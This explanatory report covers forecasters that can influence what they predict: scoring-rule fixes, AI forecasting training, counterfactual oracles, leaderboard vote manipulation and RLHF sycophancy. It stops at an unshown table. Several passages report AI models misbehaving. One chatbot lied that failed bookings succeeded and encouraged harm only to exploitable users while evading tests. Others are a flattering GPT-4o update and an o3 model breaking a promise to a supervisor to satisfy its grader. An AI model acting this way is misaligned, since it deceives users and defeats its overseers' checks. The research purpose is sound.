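Whether the stable or the optimal model is better depends on its purpose. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes that stable models can perform far worse than optimal ones and develops methods for finding the optimum directly. Finding the optimum makes sense when the loss measures real harm to whoever uses the model. But people who consult a forecast for information gain nothing from the site's lower loss at 1.0, and they would be wrong to treat the film as a sure winner.

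### How far the best score can be from the truth

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied how large this problem can be when the forecaster knows how the event will respond to each forecast but the person who sets the scoring rule does not. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, a best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent if all its probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1.

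They also derived a limit on the error. Let L be the most that a yes-or-no event's chance can change for each unit of change in the forecast. Under the Brier rule, the gap between the best-scoring forecast p and the chance that results is at most

L × |p − 0.5|.

In the film example L is 0.5, so the limit at p = 1 is 25 percentage points, and the actual gap is 20.

The gap shrinks quickly as influence weakens. If the self-consistent forecast is still 0.6 but L is 0.25, the best-scoring forecast is 0.65 and the film's chance is 61.25%. With L at 0.1, the forecast and the chance differ by only about one point. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little reason to lie under this rule.

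In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random ways for the world to respond to a forecast and obtained results for 948. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The responses were invented and followed a simple linear rule, so this figure does not estimate how real forecasts would behave.

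A self-consistent forecast can still do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run influences whether readers withdraw their money. With their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once readers had reacted. The Brier rule gives 10% and 90% the same expected loss, 0.09, although a run is far more likely at 90%. Retraining would move an initial forecast of 50% to 10%, and one of 70% to 90%. The newspaper's first guess could therefore determine whether the bank survives, even if every later forecast were an honest attempt to match the data.

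### Changing the score

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. These rules use exponential functions so that the penalty for error keeps pace with the reward for a more predictable event. But they reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and an AI model trained this way might forecast badly where accuracy earned little reward. The researchers proved that every rule that guarantees a small enough error has this drawback. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

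Another approach is to score only the error and leave out the uncertainty. Boeken and colleagues show that this works if the scorer can estimate the error without bias. Suppose two towns see the same forecast and produce independent results, y₁ and y₂, each 1 or 0. The product

(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

equals (p − q)² on average. In the film example that is 0 at the honest forecast and 0.04 at 1.0, so the site no longer gains by exaggerating. But the method needs at least two independent results from the same forecast, which a national election cannot supply.

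A prediction that Covid cases will rise may lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. Boeken and colleagues suggest making conditional forecasts instead, one for cases with distancing and one for cases without. If the forecasts affect cases only through the government's decision, they cannot change the number of cases under either policy. Ordinary scoring still fails because the government sees the result of only the policy it chooses, so a forecaster can earn a better score by steering the government towards the policy whose result is easier to predict.

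*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an example in which an adviser rewarded for accurate forecasts recommends a bad option. One option leads to any of five outcomes with equal probability, and another is certain to lead to a bad outcome. On a version of the Brier rule where higher is better, an honest forecast earns an average of 0.2 for the uncertain option and 1 for the bad one, so the adviser recommends the bad one. Oesterheld and Conitzer's remedy is to give or sell the adviser shares in the client's project and never let the adviser bet against it. The client then gets good recommendations, but can reliably learn only the recommended option's average value, not the probability of each outcome.

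In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proposes making several forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss. A decision that makes the result easier for everyone to predict then helps none of them. This removes the incentive to influence the decision through forecasts, but a forecaster who could also act on the event might still do so to make a rival's prediction wrong.

A developer can also keep the ordinary score and change the training. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods that treat outcomes as unaffected by the forecast, such as repeated retraining, lead to self-consistent forecasts when they converge. As in the bank example, the starting point may determine which forecast they reach, but the training does not favour a forecast for making the world more predictable.

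### How well the models fit the market cases

The single-forecaster models assume that the forecast itself changes the event. Only the Coinbase call comes close, and even there, Armstrong seems to have responded more to the list of words than to the odds. In the Spotify, Paris and bitcoin cases, people changed the result by acting on it directly. Oesterheld and colleagues found that a market's price is close to self-consistent if each trader has little weight in it, but having little weight does not stop a trader from changing the result with a heat source or a network of bots.

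Ottaviani and Sørensen's model allows such direct action, but it assumes that people on both sides can influence the outcome, that everyone knows this, and that no trader's purchases affect the contract price. The bitcoin contracts fit these assumptions best, since traders could push bitcoin's price up or down. In Paris, brief heating could only raise the day's maximum, so people who had bet on 18°C had no equally easy way to counteract it. The traders who routinely bet against long shots on the Spotify chart had probably not allowed for fake streams, and anyone who bought many "Earrings" contracts would have raised their price. In both the Paris and Spotify cases, less of the interference would have cancelled out than the model predicts.

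None of the five main cases resembles Alice and Bob's vote. The dispute over the missile strike is closer, because the token holders who vote on such disputes would be in Alice and Bob's position if they also held contracts. Chakraborty and Das mention another platform, Augur, where the people who report results can bet on them.

An exchange cannot adopt Shi and colleagues' solution, because every contract has two sides, so somebody always profits if the event does not happen. A firm that pays its own staff for forecasts could use it, and so could a developer who chooses how an AI system is scored.

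Another difference is that traders gain most by making a long shot come true, while a forecaster trained on the Brier rule gains most by interfering with events that could go either way. Making an event certain would save the forecaster at most the q(1 − q) that an honest forecast loses on average, where q is the event's original probability. That is about 0.03 for an event with a 3% chance and 0.25 for one at even odds.

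## Training AI forecasters on outcomes they can affect

Developers now use reinforcement learning with the Brier rule to train language models as forecasters. The model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. Prediction markets are a convenient source of questions because every closed contract has a date, a written rule and a known result.

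Almost all training of AI forecasters uses events that were over before the model answered, so the model could not have changed them. A model could affect the outcome if developers score it on live events while people read its forecasts, or while it can send messages, buy things or trade.

### How developers train and test forecasters

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, then repeated the training with 100,000 automatically generated questions added. For each market question, the model saw news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and gave a probability. On 1,265 later questions, the combined forecasts of seven runs had an average Brier loss of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151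 for Polymarket's prices.

Prediction markets supply too few questions for large-scale training, so in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made their own from the news. They had language models write questions from about 248,000 articles and discard the faulty ones, which left 52,183. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on these questions matched much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025.

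Both teams chose the background material in advance. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, instead let a model run its own web searches while training on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions its loss was 0.254, marginally better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Both are slightly worse than the 0.250 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those that traders had priced between 10 and 90 cents. They also hid the prices from the models. When they revealed them, the models scored about as well as the traders, but none reliably beat them. Training did improve calibration, reducing the average gap between stated probabilities and the frequency of events from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points.

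Other groups have trained on similar or larger collections. Afifi and colleagues report that Jeen and colleagues used about 10,000 questions to train an open model from OpenAI, which then scored slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model on 500 stocks and about 2.1 million news articles to make forecasts from one to 126 trading days ahead. It outperformed every leading model in the comparison.

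Developers also enter models in live tournaments on events that have not happened yet, such as those on the forecasting platform Metaculus. This rules out leaked answers, but the results can take months. Chandak and colleagues consider waiting for events too slow for training, so training on past events, which is safer, has also been more practical.

### When a forecaster can change the outcome

One of Chandak and colleagues' sample questions is who would become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. Parliament confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko, and a model that answers the question afterwards cannot change that outcome, even if it can browse the web.

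The model can still cheat by finding the answer. Afifi and colleagues therefore blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the forecast, and had another language model check the rest. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model without removing leaked answers from the questions, its forecasting got worse, possibly because it had learned shortcuts. A model that could edit the developer's files might also change the recorded outcomes. That would be source tampering, which the developer can prevent by denying the model access to those files.

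Training can reinforce a model for influencing outcomes only if the outcome is still undecided, some of the model's output reaches a person or system that can affect it, and the resulting score is used in training or in choosing which model to keep. A sealed forecast of tomorrow's vote doesn't meet the second condition. If the forecast is published but never scored, it may still change the vote, but the third condition isn't met.

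A small change can take a trading agent from betting on outcomes it cannot affect to betting on outcomes it can. Turtel and colleagues calculated that betting on one contract per test question would have earned their model $52, but they placed no real bets. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) has agents trade in replays of past markets, where one built on the small model gpt-4.1-nano lost money. In neither case could a trade affect the outcome. If a developer connected such an agent to real accounts and trained it on its profits, the agent would be in the same position as the traders who pushed the price of bitcoin.

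Hudson points out that a model trained only on historical data might still exploit its influence once it is in use, if it has learned to pursue good scores in general and can tell that its forecasts now affect outcomes.

Training data can also include resolved questions whose outcomes other people manipulated. A model trained on Kalshi's "Earrings" contract would learn that the song reached number one, because Kalshi settled the contract that way. Afifi and colleagues' filters would have excluded this contract, which traded at about 2.5 cents. They would also have excluded the five-minute bitcoin contracts, because forecasts had to be made at least a week ahead. But the researchers chose those filters for other reasons, and training on a dataset without them could reward a model for predicting which contracts somebody will rig.

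### Whether training finds the route

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests to see which training methods would lead a model to discover such influence. In one, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for any single round was zero. But if its prediction for one of them exceeded 0.5, the other became exactly zero in the next round. The model could therefore make the next round easier by scoring worse in the current one.

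Ordinary training, which reduces the error in the current round, almost never taught models to make the inflated prediction. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make the inflated prediction. Models that had made their own task easier had lower errors when they were compared, so the procedure made more copies of them.

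In a second test, the learner played a game in which cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round. The researchers set it to count only its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. A simple learning method behaved as intended, but population-based training again led to cooperation, as did another outer procedure that adjusted the learner to raise its total reward over several rounds.

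Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any outer procedure. It tended to repeat its choices, so when it cooperated, it usually also received the reward for cooperating in the previous round. A training method can therefore exploit a delayed effect without looking ahead.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited its successor. In most settings, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training, but with ten learners and very frequent comparisons it still appeared up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed readers' interests and which readers stayed. Population-based training improved the news system's accuracy sooner but also changed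 its readership faster. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate systems could not exploit their influence on readers.

A developer could accidentally recreate population-based training by running several versions of a live forecaster, publishing their forecasts and keeping whichever version scored best. This would select for influence over outcomes, even if no version had learned from its own influence.

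Hudson trained a small neural network to predict the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. The training calculation explicitly included the effect of each prediction on the decision-maker's choice, which made influence easier for the network to find. With ordinary scoring, the network became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose but less accurate about the actions overall. It was steering the decision-maker towards predictable results, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped growing. Scoring forecasters against each other prevented this steering and also stopped it in networks that had already learned it. In one version, it stopped the steering faster than removing the influence from the training calculation did.

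All of these are toy systems, and there is very little later evidence on language models. No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model forecaster on events it could influence and measured whether it learned to influence them. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) tested competing language models on choosing software tests that would help a weaker judge compare two pieces of code. This shows whether the models supply useful information, but not whether they change events. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) addresses the earlier step of detecting, by intervention, whether a prediction changes its outcome.

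Researchers could test this directly in a simulated town whose residents read forecasts, without using real elections or markets. They could train one group of models on forecasts published to the residents and another on forecasts kept sealed, then compare how often each group exaggerates.

### How far a model could move people

Persuasion is the most obvious way for a language model to affect an event. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems shifted people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. In a fundraising experiment, talking to the AI raised the amount people donated from a £1 bonus by 21.3 pence compared with having an unrelated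 conversation, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, its advantage over the debaters disappeared. A forecaster that publishes only a probability would therefore be much less able to persuade people than one that publishes long explanations.

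Most of the effect also fades. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months.

People also have to be willing to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had moved by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

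After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the researchers added features encouraging everyone to discuss economics. Even with those features, the share reached only 60%.

A rough calculation shows how much effects of these sizes could lower a forecaster's loss. Suppose polls put a referendum at 50–50, with a standard error of 3 points. A chatbot covertly reaches a tenth of voters and raises support for Yes among them by 1 point. Total support then rises by 0.1 points, and the chance of a Yes rises from 50% to about 51.3%. An honest forecaster's expected Brier loss falls only from 0.2500 to 0.2498, which would hardly affect training. If the chatbot instead moved the same voters by 21 points, the chance of a Yes would rise to about 76% and the loss would fall to 0.18. But that would require open conversations with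 a tenth of the electorate, all pushing the same way, with an effect that lasted until the vote.

A forecaster could more easily change events that depend on one person. It could change whether Brian Armstrong says a word on an earnings call by influencing him alone, without having to persuade a tenth of the electorate.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", a system that answers as if it expected nobody to read the answer. One way to train it has four steps:

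1. The model makes a forecast.
2. A random draw decides whether to withhold it, say one time in 20.
3. If the draw withholds the forecast, nobody sees it, and the developer scores it once the event is over.
4. Otherwise people read the forecast, and the developer never scores it.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive because what happens when people read the answer has no effect on the score. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is withheld only inside the system's planning model, so users always get their answer. The system then depends on that model being right about what would have happened if the answer had been withheld.

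In the earlier example of a website whose forecast affects a film's chance of winning the weekend, the film might have a 40% chance if the site publishes nothing. The oracle learns to forecast 40%, but under the earlier formula, publishing that number raises the chance to 50%, so the forecast is accurate only if it isn't published. This is a serious objection if people want to know what will happen, but less so for warnings. A forecast of the damage a flood would do if nobody prepared is useful even if people then prepare and the damage is smaller.

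The method also needs a lot of live questions. A developer who withholds one forecast in 20 would need about 42,000 questions to collect as many scored forecasts as Afifi and colleagues had training questions. Withholding also has to be complete, because if another copy of the model publishes the same forecast elsewhere, people will react to that one. An agent that sends emails while researching its answer may also have changed the event before the draw.

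Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry. A forecaster that reports only a probability comes close to this design, although the film example shows that even one number can have an effect.

### Asking for a forecast under each response

A developer can also ask for conditional forecasts, one for each possible response, and score only the forecast for the response people choose. Besides the Covid case, Boeken and colleagues give the existing example of climate projections, in which scientists predict temperatures separately for different levels of pollution.

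This works only if the listed responses cover every way the forecast can affect the result. Listing the government's policies with and without distancing is not enough if the public also reads the Covid forecast and stays at home. In Hudson's example, a professor chooses where to have lunch. Forecasts for each restaurant leave out the choice of dish, so a forecaster could predict that the professor won't enjoy the meal and so steer them to a cheap, predictable one.

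The larger objection is that ordinary scoring still rewards a forecaster for steering people towards a predictable choice. Choosing at random some of the time would let the developer test the forecasts for every response, but it would occasionally mean adopting a policy that looks bad, which is acceptable when choosing a restaurant but not when responding to a pandemic.

### Making forecasters compete

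Hudson's joint scoring gives each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others, so any gain that they all share cancels.

Suppose the film website publishes the average of two forecasts, and both forecasters say 100%. The film's chance is then 80%. If one forecaster switches to 60%, the average drops to 80% and the film's chance to 70%. The forecaster that switched has a squared error of 0.01 and its rival has 0.09, so the more honest forecast has the lower error by 0.08. When both say 60%, the film's chance is also 60% and neither can gain by changing its answer.

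A common training method already does something similar. Afifi and colleagues had their model attempt each question eight times and compared each attempt's score with the average of the eight. If a developer used this method on live questions, all eight attempts would share one real outcome, so the advantage of a more predictable world would largely cancel out. It would not cancel out if scores were compared across different questions.

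The extra computing is modest, but Hudson's proof assumes that the forecasters share the same beliefs, an assumption Hudson and colleagues restate in their 2026 paper. When forecasters' beliefs differ, competition can give them a reason to interfere with the outcome. Suppose one forecaster says 90%, the other says 50%, and the true chance is 70%. Their expected scores are equal, but if the first can make the event certain, it gains a lead of 0.24, just as a trader gains by making a bet come true. Joint scoring is therefore better suited to forecasters that can only publish numbers than to agents with other tools.

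### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the consequences of forecasts out of training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the first version of their "Scientist AI", a system that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version.

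They would first relabel the training data. A newspaper's statement X becomes "this newspaper claimed X", while direct measurements and proofs count as facts. The model then has to estimate whether X is true as part of explaining why someone claimed it, instead of learning to imitate the claim.

Next, they would train the predictor on this fixed dataset to estimate probabilities. The results of publishing its forecasts could not affect its training or help developers choose which version to keep. Researchers who later recorded those results could add them only to the data for a new training run. This would prevent developers from accidentally selecting predictors by their live scores, a process that resembles population-based training.

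Finally, a separate program would decide what to publish. The predictor could estimate what would happen after each possible forecast, and the program would choose among the self-consistent ones by written rules that people could inspect. In the earlier bank example, the program could pick the 10% forecast because publishing it makes a run least likely. The forecast would still influence depositors, but someone would have chosen that influence openly. The program would also withhold an answer if the predictor estimated that it was too likely to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) describes using the predictor in a similar way to supervise an AI agent, by estimating the consequences of a software patch that the agent proposes to install.

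Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

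Those numbers are invented, and the paper does not measure either quantity for a real system. It also specifies what the relabelling must achieve without giving a finished method. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor. A company that sells forecasts will also want to keep the version that did best with customers, which the design forbids.

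### Applying the market remedies to training

The traders in the market cases chose to interfere with outcomes, usually paid something to do it and risked punishment. Training, however, can reinforce interference that nobody intended. Suppose an agent publishes a paragraph with each forecast, and some paragraphs happen to be more alarming than others. If readers respond to the alarming ones in ways that make the forecasts come true, those forecasts will score better, and training on the scores will make alarming paragraphs more common.

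Remedies that make an outcome harder to move therefore transfer better to AI forecasters than those that rely on deterrence. Averaging the outcome over time and combining independent sources both work whether or not the forecaster intends to manipulate it. A forecaster scored on Polymarket's one-minute average bitcoin price would have as little to gain from briefly moving the price as the traders Dai and colleagues studied. Using questions that take longer to resolve is less reliable, because it also gives an agent with tools more time to affect the result.

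A developer can wait for corrections more easily than an exchange can, because it has no winners waiting to be paid. It can also drop a suspicious question altogether if it does so before training on the score. After training, it may have to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the training done since then.

A position limit corresponds to a cap on how much one question can affect training. The Brier rule already keeps each loss between 0 and 1, but if interference carries no penalty, a cap only slows the model in learning to interfere. The developer can deduct points for each message the model sends or dollar it spends, which would discourage needless actions but also useful research.

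Developers have no direct equivalent of prosecution, since a model has no money or freedom to lose. They can deduct points when they detect that a model influenced an outcome, but training would then favour the kinds of influence they fail to detect. Detection should at least be easier than it was for Kalshi and Spotify, which each had only part of the evidence, because a developer can record both the model's forecasts and everything it did before the event.

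In AI training, barring insiders means not scoring a model on events that it or its copies control. A shopping agent should not earn points for predicting how many orders it will place. The developer also has to consider other systems that could act on the model's behalf, as a trader's friends could for the trader.

Of the remedies available to prediction markets, refusing a question transfers best to training AI forecasters. An exchange that refuses a question loses fees and may lose customers to a competitor, while a developer can use another question. Chandak and colleagues discarded 93% of the questions their software generated, for reasons of quality and format, and still had enough to train a competitive forecaster.

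### Choosing questions for a training set

The six risk features from the market cases can help a developer decide which questions to keep. The table applies these features to four examples, two adapted from the training papers.

| Question | Main risk features | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who became Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025? | One decisive vote, but it is over | Include |
| Will the president say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at today's press conference? | One speaker, a threshold and a free action | Exclude while live |
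| How far will a large company's average share price next month be from today's price? | Traders can move it, but there is no threshold or single decisive moment | Include if the model cannot trade and its forecast stays sealed |
| Will the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport reach 22°C tomorrow? | One sensor, one reading, a threshold and a cheap action | Rewrite before including |

Turtel and colleagues' model answered a question much like the second one, about a press conference with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. This was harmless because the press conference was already over. One version of the model gave a probability of zero, and a live forecast like that might tempt a speaker to prove it wrong. The developer loses little by waiting until the press conference ends before using the question, and then giving the model only information from before it began.

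The share-price question is acceptable because the market cannot react to a sealed forecast. If the model could trade, it might still have little effect on a large company's share price, but the developer would have to check this for every stock, and using past prices would be simpler.

A model that only publishes forecasts cannot change the temperature in Paris, but an agent that can hire people could pay someone to tamper with the sensor. Bettors might also tamper with it for their own reasons and leave a false result in the training data. The temperature question therefore needs the same fixes as the Paris contracts: several stations, hourly averages and time for Météo-France to check the readings.

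## Human ratings as a target: leaderboard votes, reward models and user feedback

Developers training a forecaster can drop any question whose answer the model could affect, but developers training a chatbot on human ratings can't, because every rating is a reaction to something the chatbot wrote. Visitors to the website Arena (formerly LMArena) vote on chatbots' answers, and the votes rank the chatbots and settle bets on which company has the best AI model. Developers also use this kind of data to build reward models, which learn to predict human ratings and then score another model's answers during its training.

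### Votes that settle bets

An Arena visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then reveals the names and converts the votes into scores. If one model is d points ahead of another, voters should prefer its answer with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

On November 24, 2026, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, led the text ranking with 1,539 and 1,528 points, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). An 11-point lead means voters prefer Carbon to Argon only 51.6% of the time.

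Kalshi's monthly contracts are bets on a named model, and Polymarket's are bets on a company. On December 31, 2026, Kalshi will check the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon. Polymarket's monthly contracts attracted $36.3 million of trading in December 2025 and $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* excludes any revision to the ranking after a contract expires. A weekly version, Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026), usually pays within an hour of the result. These contracts have five of the six risk features from the market cases, all except a single person in control.

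Both exchanges use the ranking without "style control", Arena's adjustment for features such as an answer's length and formatting. A model can therefore win partly because its answers look better.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that roughly a thousand fake votes were enough to promote or demote a chosen model in an offline simulation without bot protection or other defences. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because the researchers could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. Arena already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, among other defences, and it worked with the researchers to add more, such as logins. The researchers estimate that these defences substantially raise the cost of an attack, so a thousand votes would probably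 not be enough on the real site.

No bettor is publicly known to have rigged Arena's votes, and Castle, which discusses the incentive at length, names no case. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a bettor might need to close a gap of only a few points. Like the Spotify contract's rules, the trading rules in Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?* bar insiders but not an outsider with many accounts.

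Some of the contracts are too small to pay for a serious attack. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?* shows 105 traders and about $8,000 of trading in a one-day contract. The monthly contracts are much larger, but Arena also has a valuable business to protect. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June.

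### Picking the best of many versions

Developers can also raise their scores without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

Arena disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any company test as many versions as Arena had capacity for. It also objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

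Picking the best of ten versions could plausibly gain 100 points only if the versions really differ. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. When the critics submitted the same model twice, it scored 1,069 and 1,054, with margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation from chance alone is only 10 to 14 points, and the best of ten identical copies would gain about 15 to 21 points.

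In that case, LMArena argues, choosing the best version is a real improvement. The chosen version is better at winning votes, but a developer who selects for votes also selects for flattery and attractive formatting, much as Krueger and colleagues' population-based training selected models that had made their own task easier. New votes would correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that a model earned by pleasing voters.

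The critics also reported a 112% gain in performance from training on Arena's data, but Arena replied that they had measured it on a fixed set of 500 test items with an AI judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much such training would help with human voters.

### How ratings become a reward

Developers build a reward model in much the same way that Arena builds its ranking, except that it scores individual answers instead of whole chatbots:

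1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt.
2. The developer trains the reward model to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
3. The developer trains a chatbot by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as the reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in a chatbot. Suppose 62% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The reward model learns a gap of ln(62/38) = 0.49 between their scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the chatbot's original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the best strategy multiplies the odds of the confident answer by e^(0.49/β). If β is 0.1, a chatbot that originally gave the two answers equally often would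 end up giving the confident one more than 99% of the time.

A chatbot can raise its ratings without doing better work by changing what the rater believes, feels or wants. It might say that it has booked a flight when the booking failed, or praise a bad poem. Both resemble source tampering, because they raise the rating without improving the help. Persuading someone who wanted to quit smoking that smoking is fine is closer to outcome influence, because it changes what would satisfy the person, who may then be truly satisfied with the conversation.

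### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a language model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a safety-trained, eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. Other language models played the users, in conversations started from 128,000 different prompts. These users discussed personal problems, asked about politics, wanted advice on risky choices or asked for help with bookings.

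Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted that a booking had failed. They could not see the error themselves, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft when users wanted approval for them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in these personal conversations "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, but the result held without that hint. Average ratings and ordinary spot checks could easily miss behaviour that affects one user in 50. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want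 to hear) found no difference between this model and the original.

The experiment shows that models can learn such strategies in training, but not how often real users would reward them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users and that their setup for advice on risky choices was unrealistic. They saw similar changes in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are now old and small. Two later pieces of evidence come from much larger systems, one of which had hundreds of millions of users.

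### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

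OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This is good evidence that a developer can release a much more flattering model after adding user ratings to its training. It is weaker evidence that the ratings were the main cause, because OpenAI also changed other things, including how the model used memory and newer data, and did not publish separate tests of each change. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

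The checks before release had a related weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the older model. The users seemed to like it, but flattery that wins a thumbs-up in training will probably win one in the test too, so the test was not an independent check. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to block a release over concerns like the testers' even when the measurements look good.

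### Models that side with their grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader wants and do that. This is hard to detect, because a model that optimizes for the grader's verdict behaves the same as one that optimizes for the user's wishes whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models favour a grader's preferences over their developer's by changing what the models believed about each. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. If the first copy is more inclined than the second to finish tasks at any cost, the model gives more weight to the grader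 than to the leadership. The two preferences must conflict, because a model told only that the grader likes something might assume that everyone else likes it too.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

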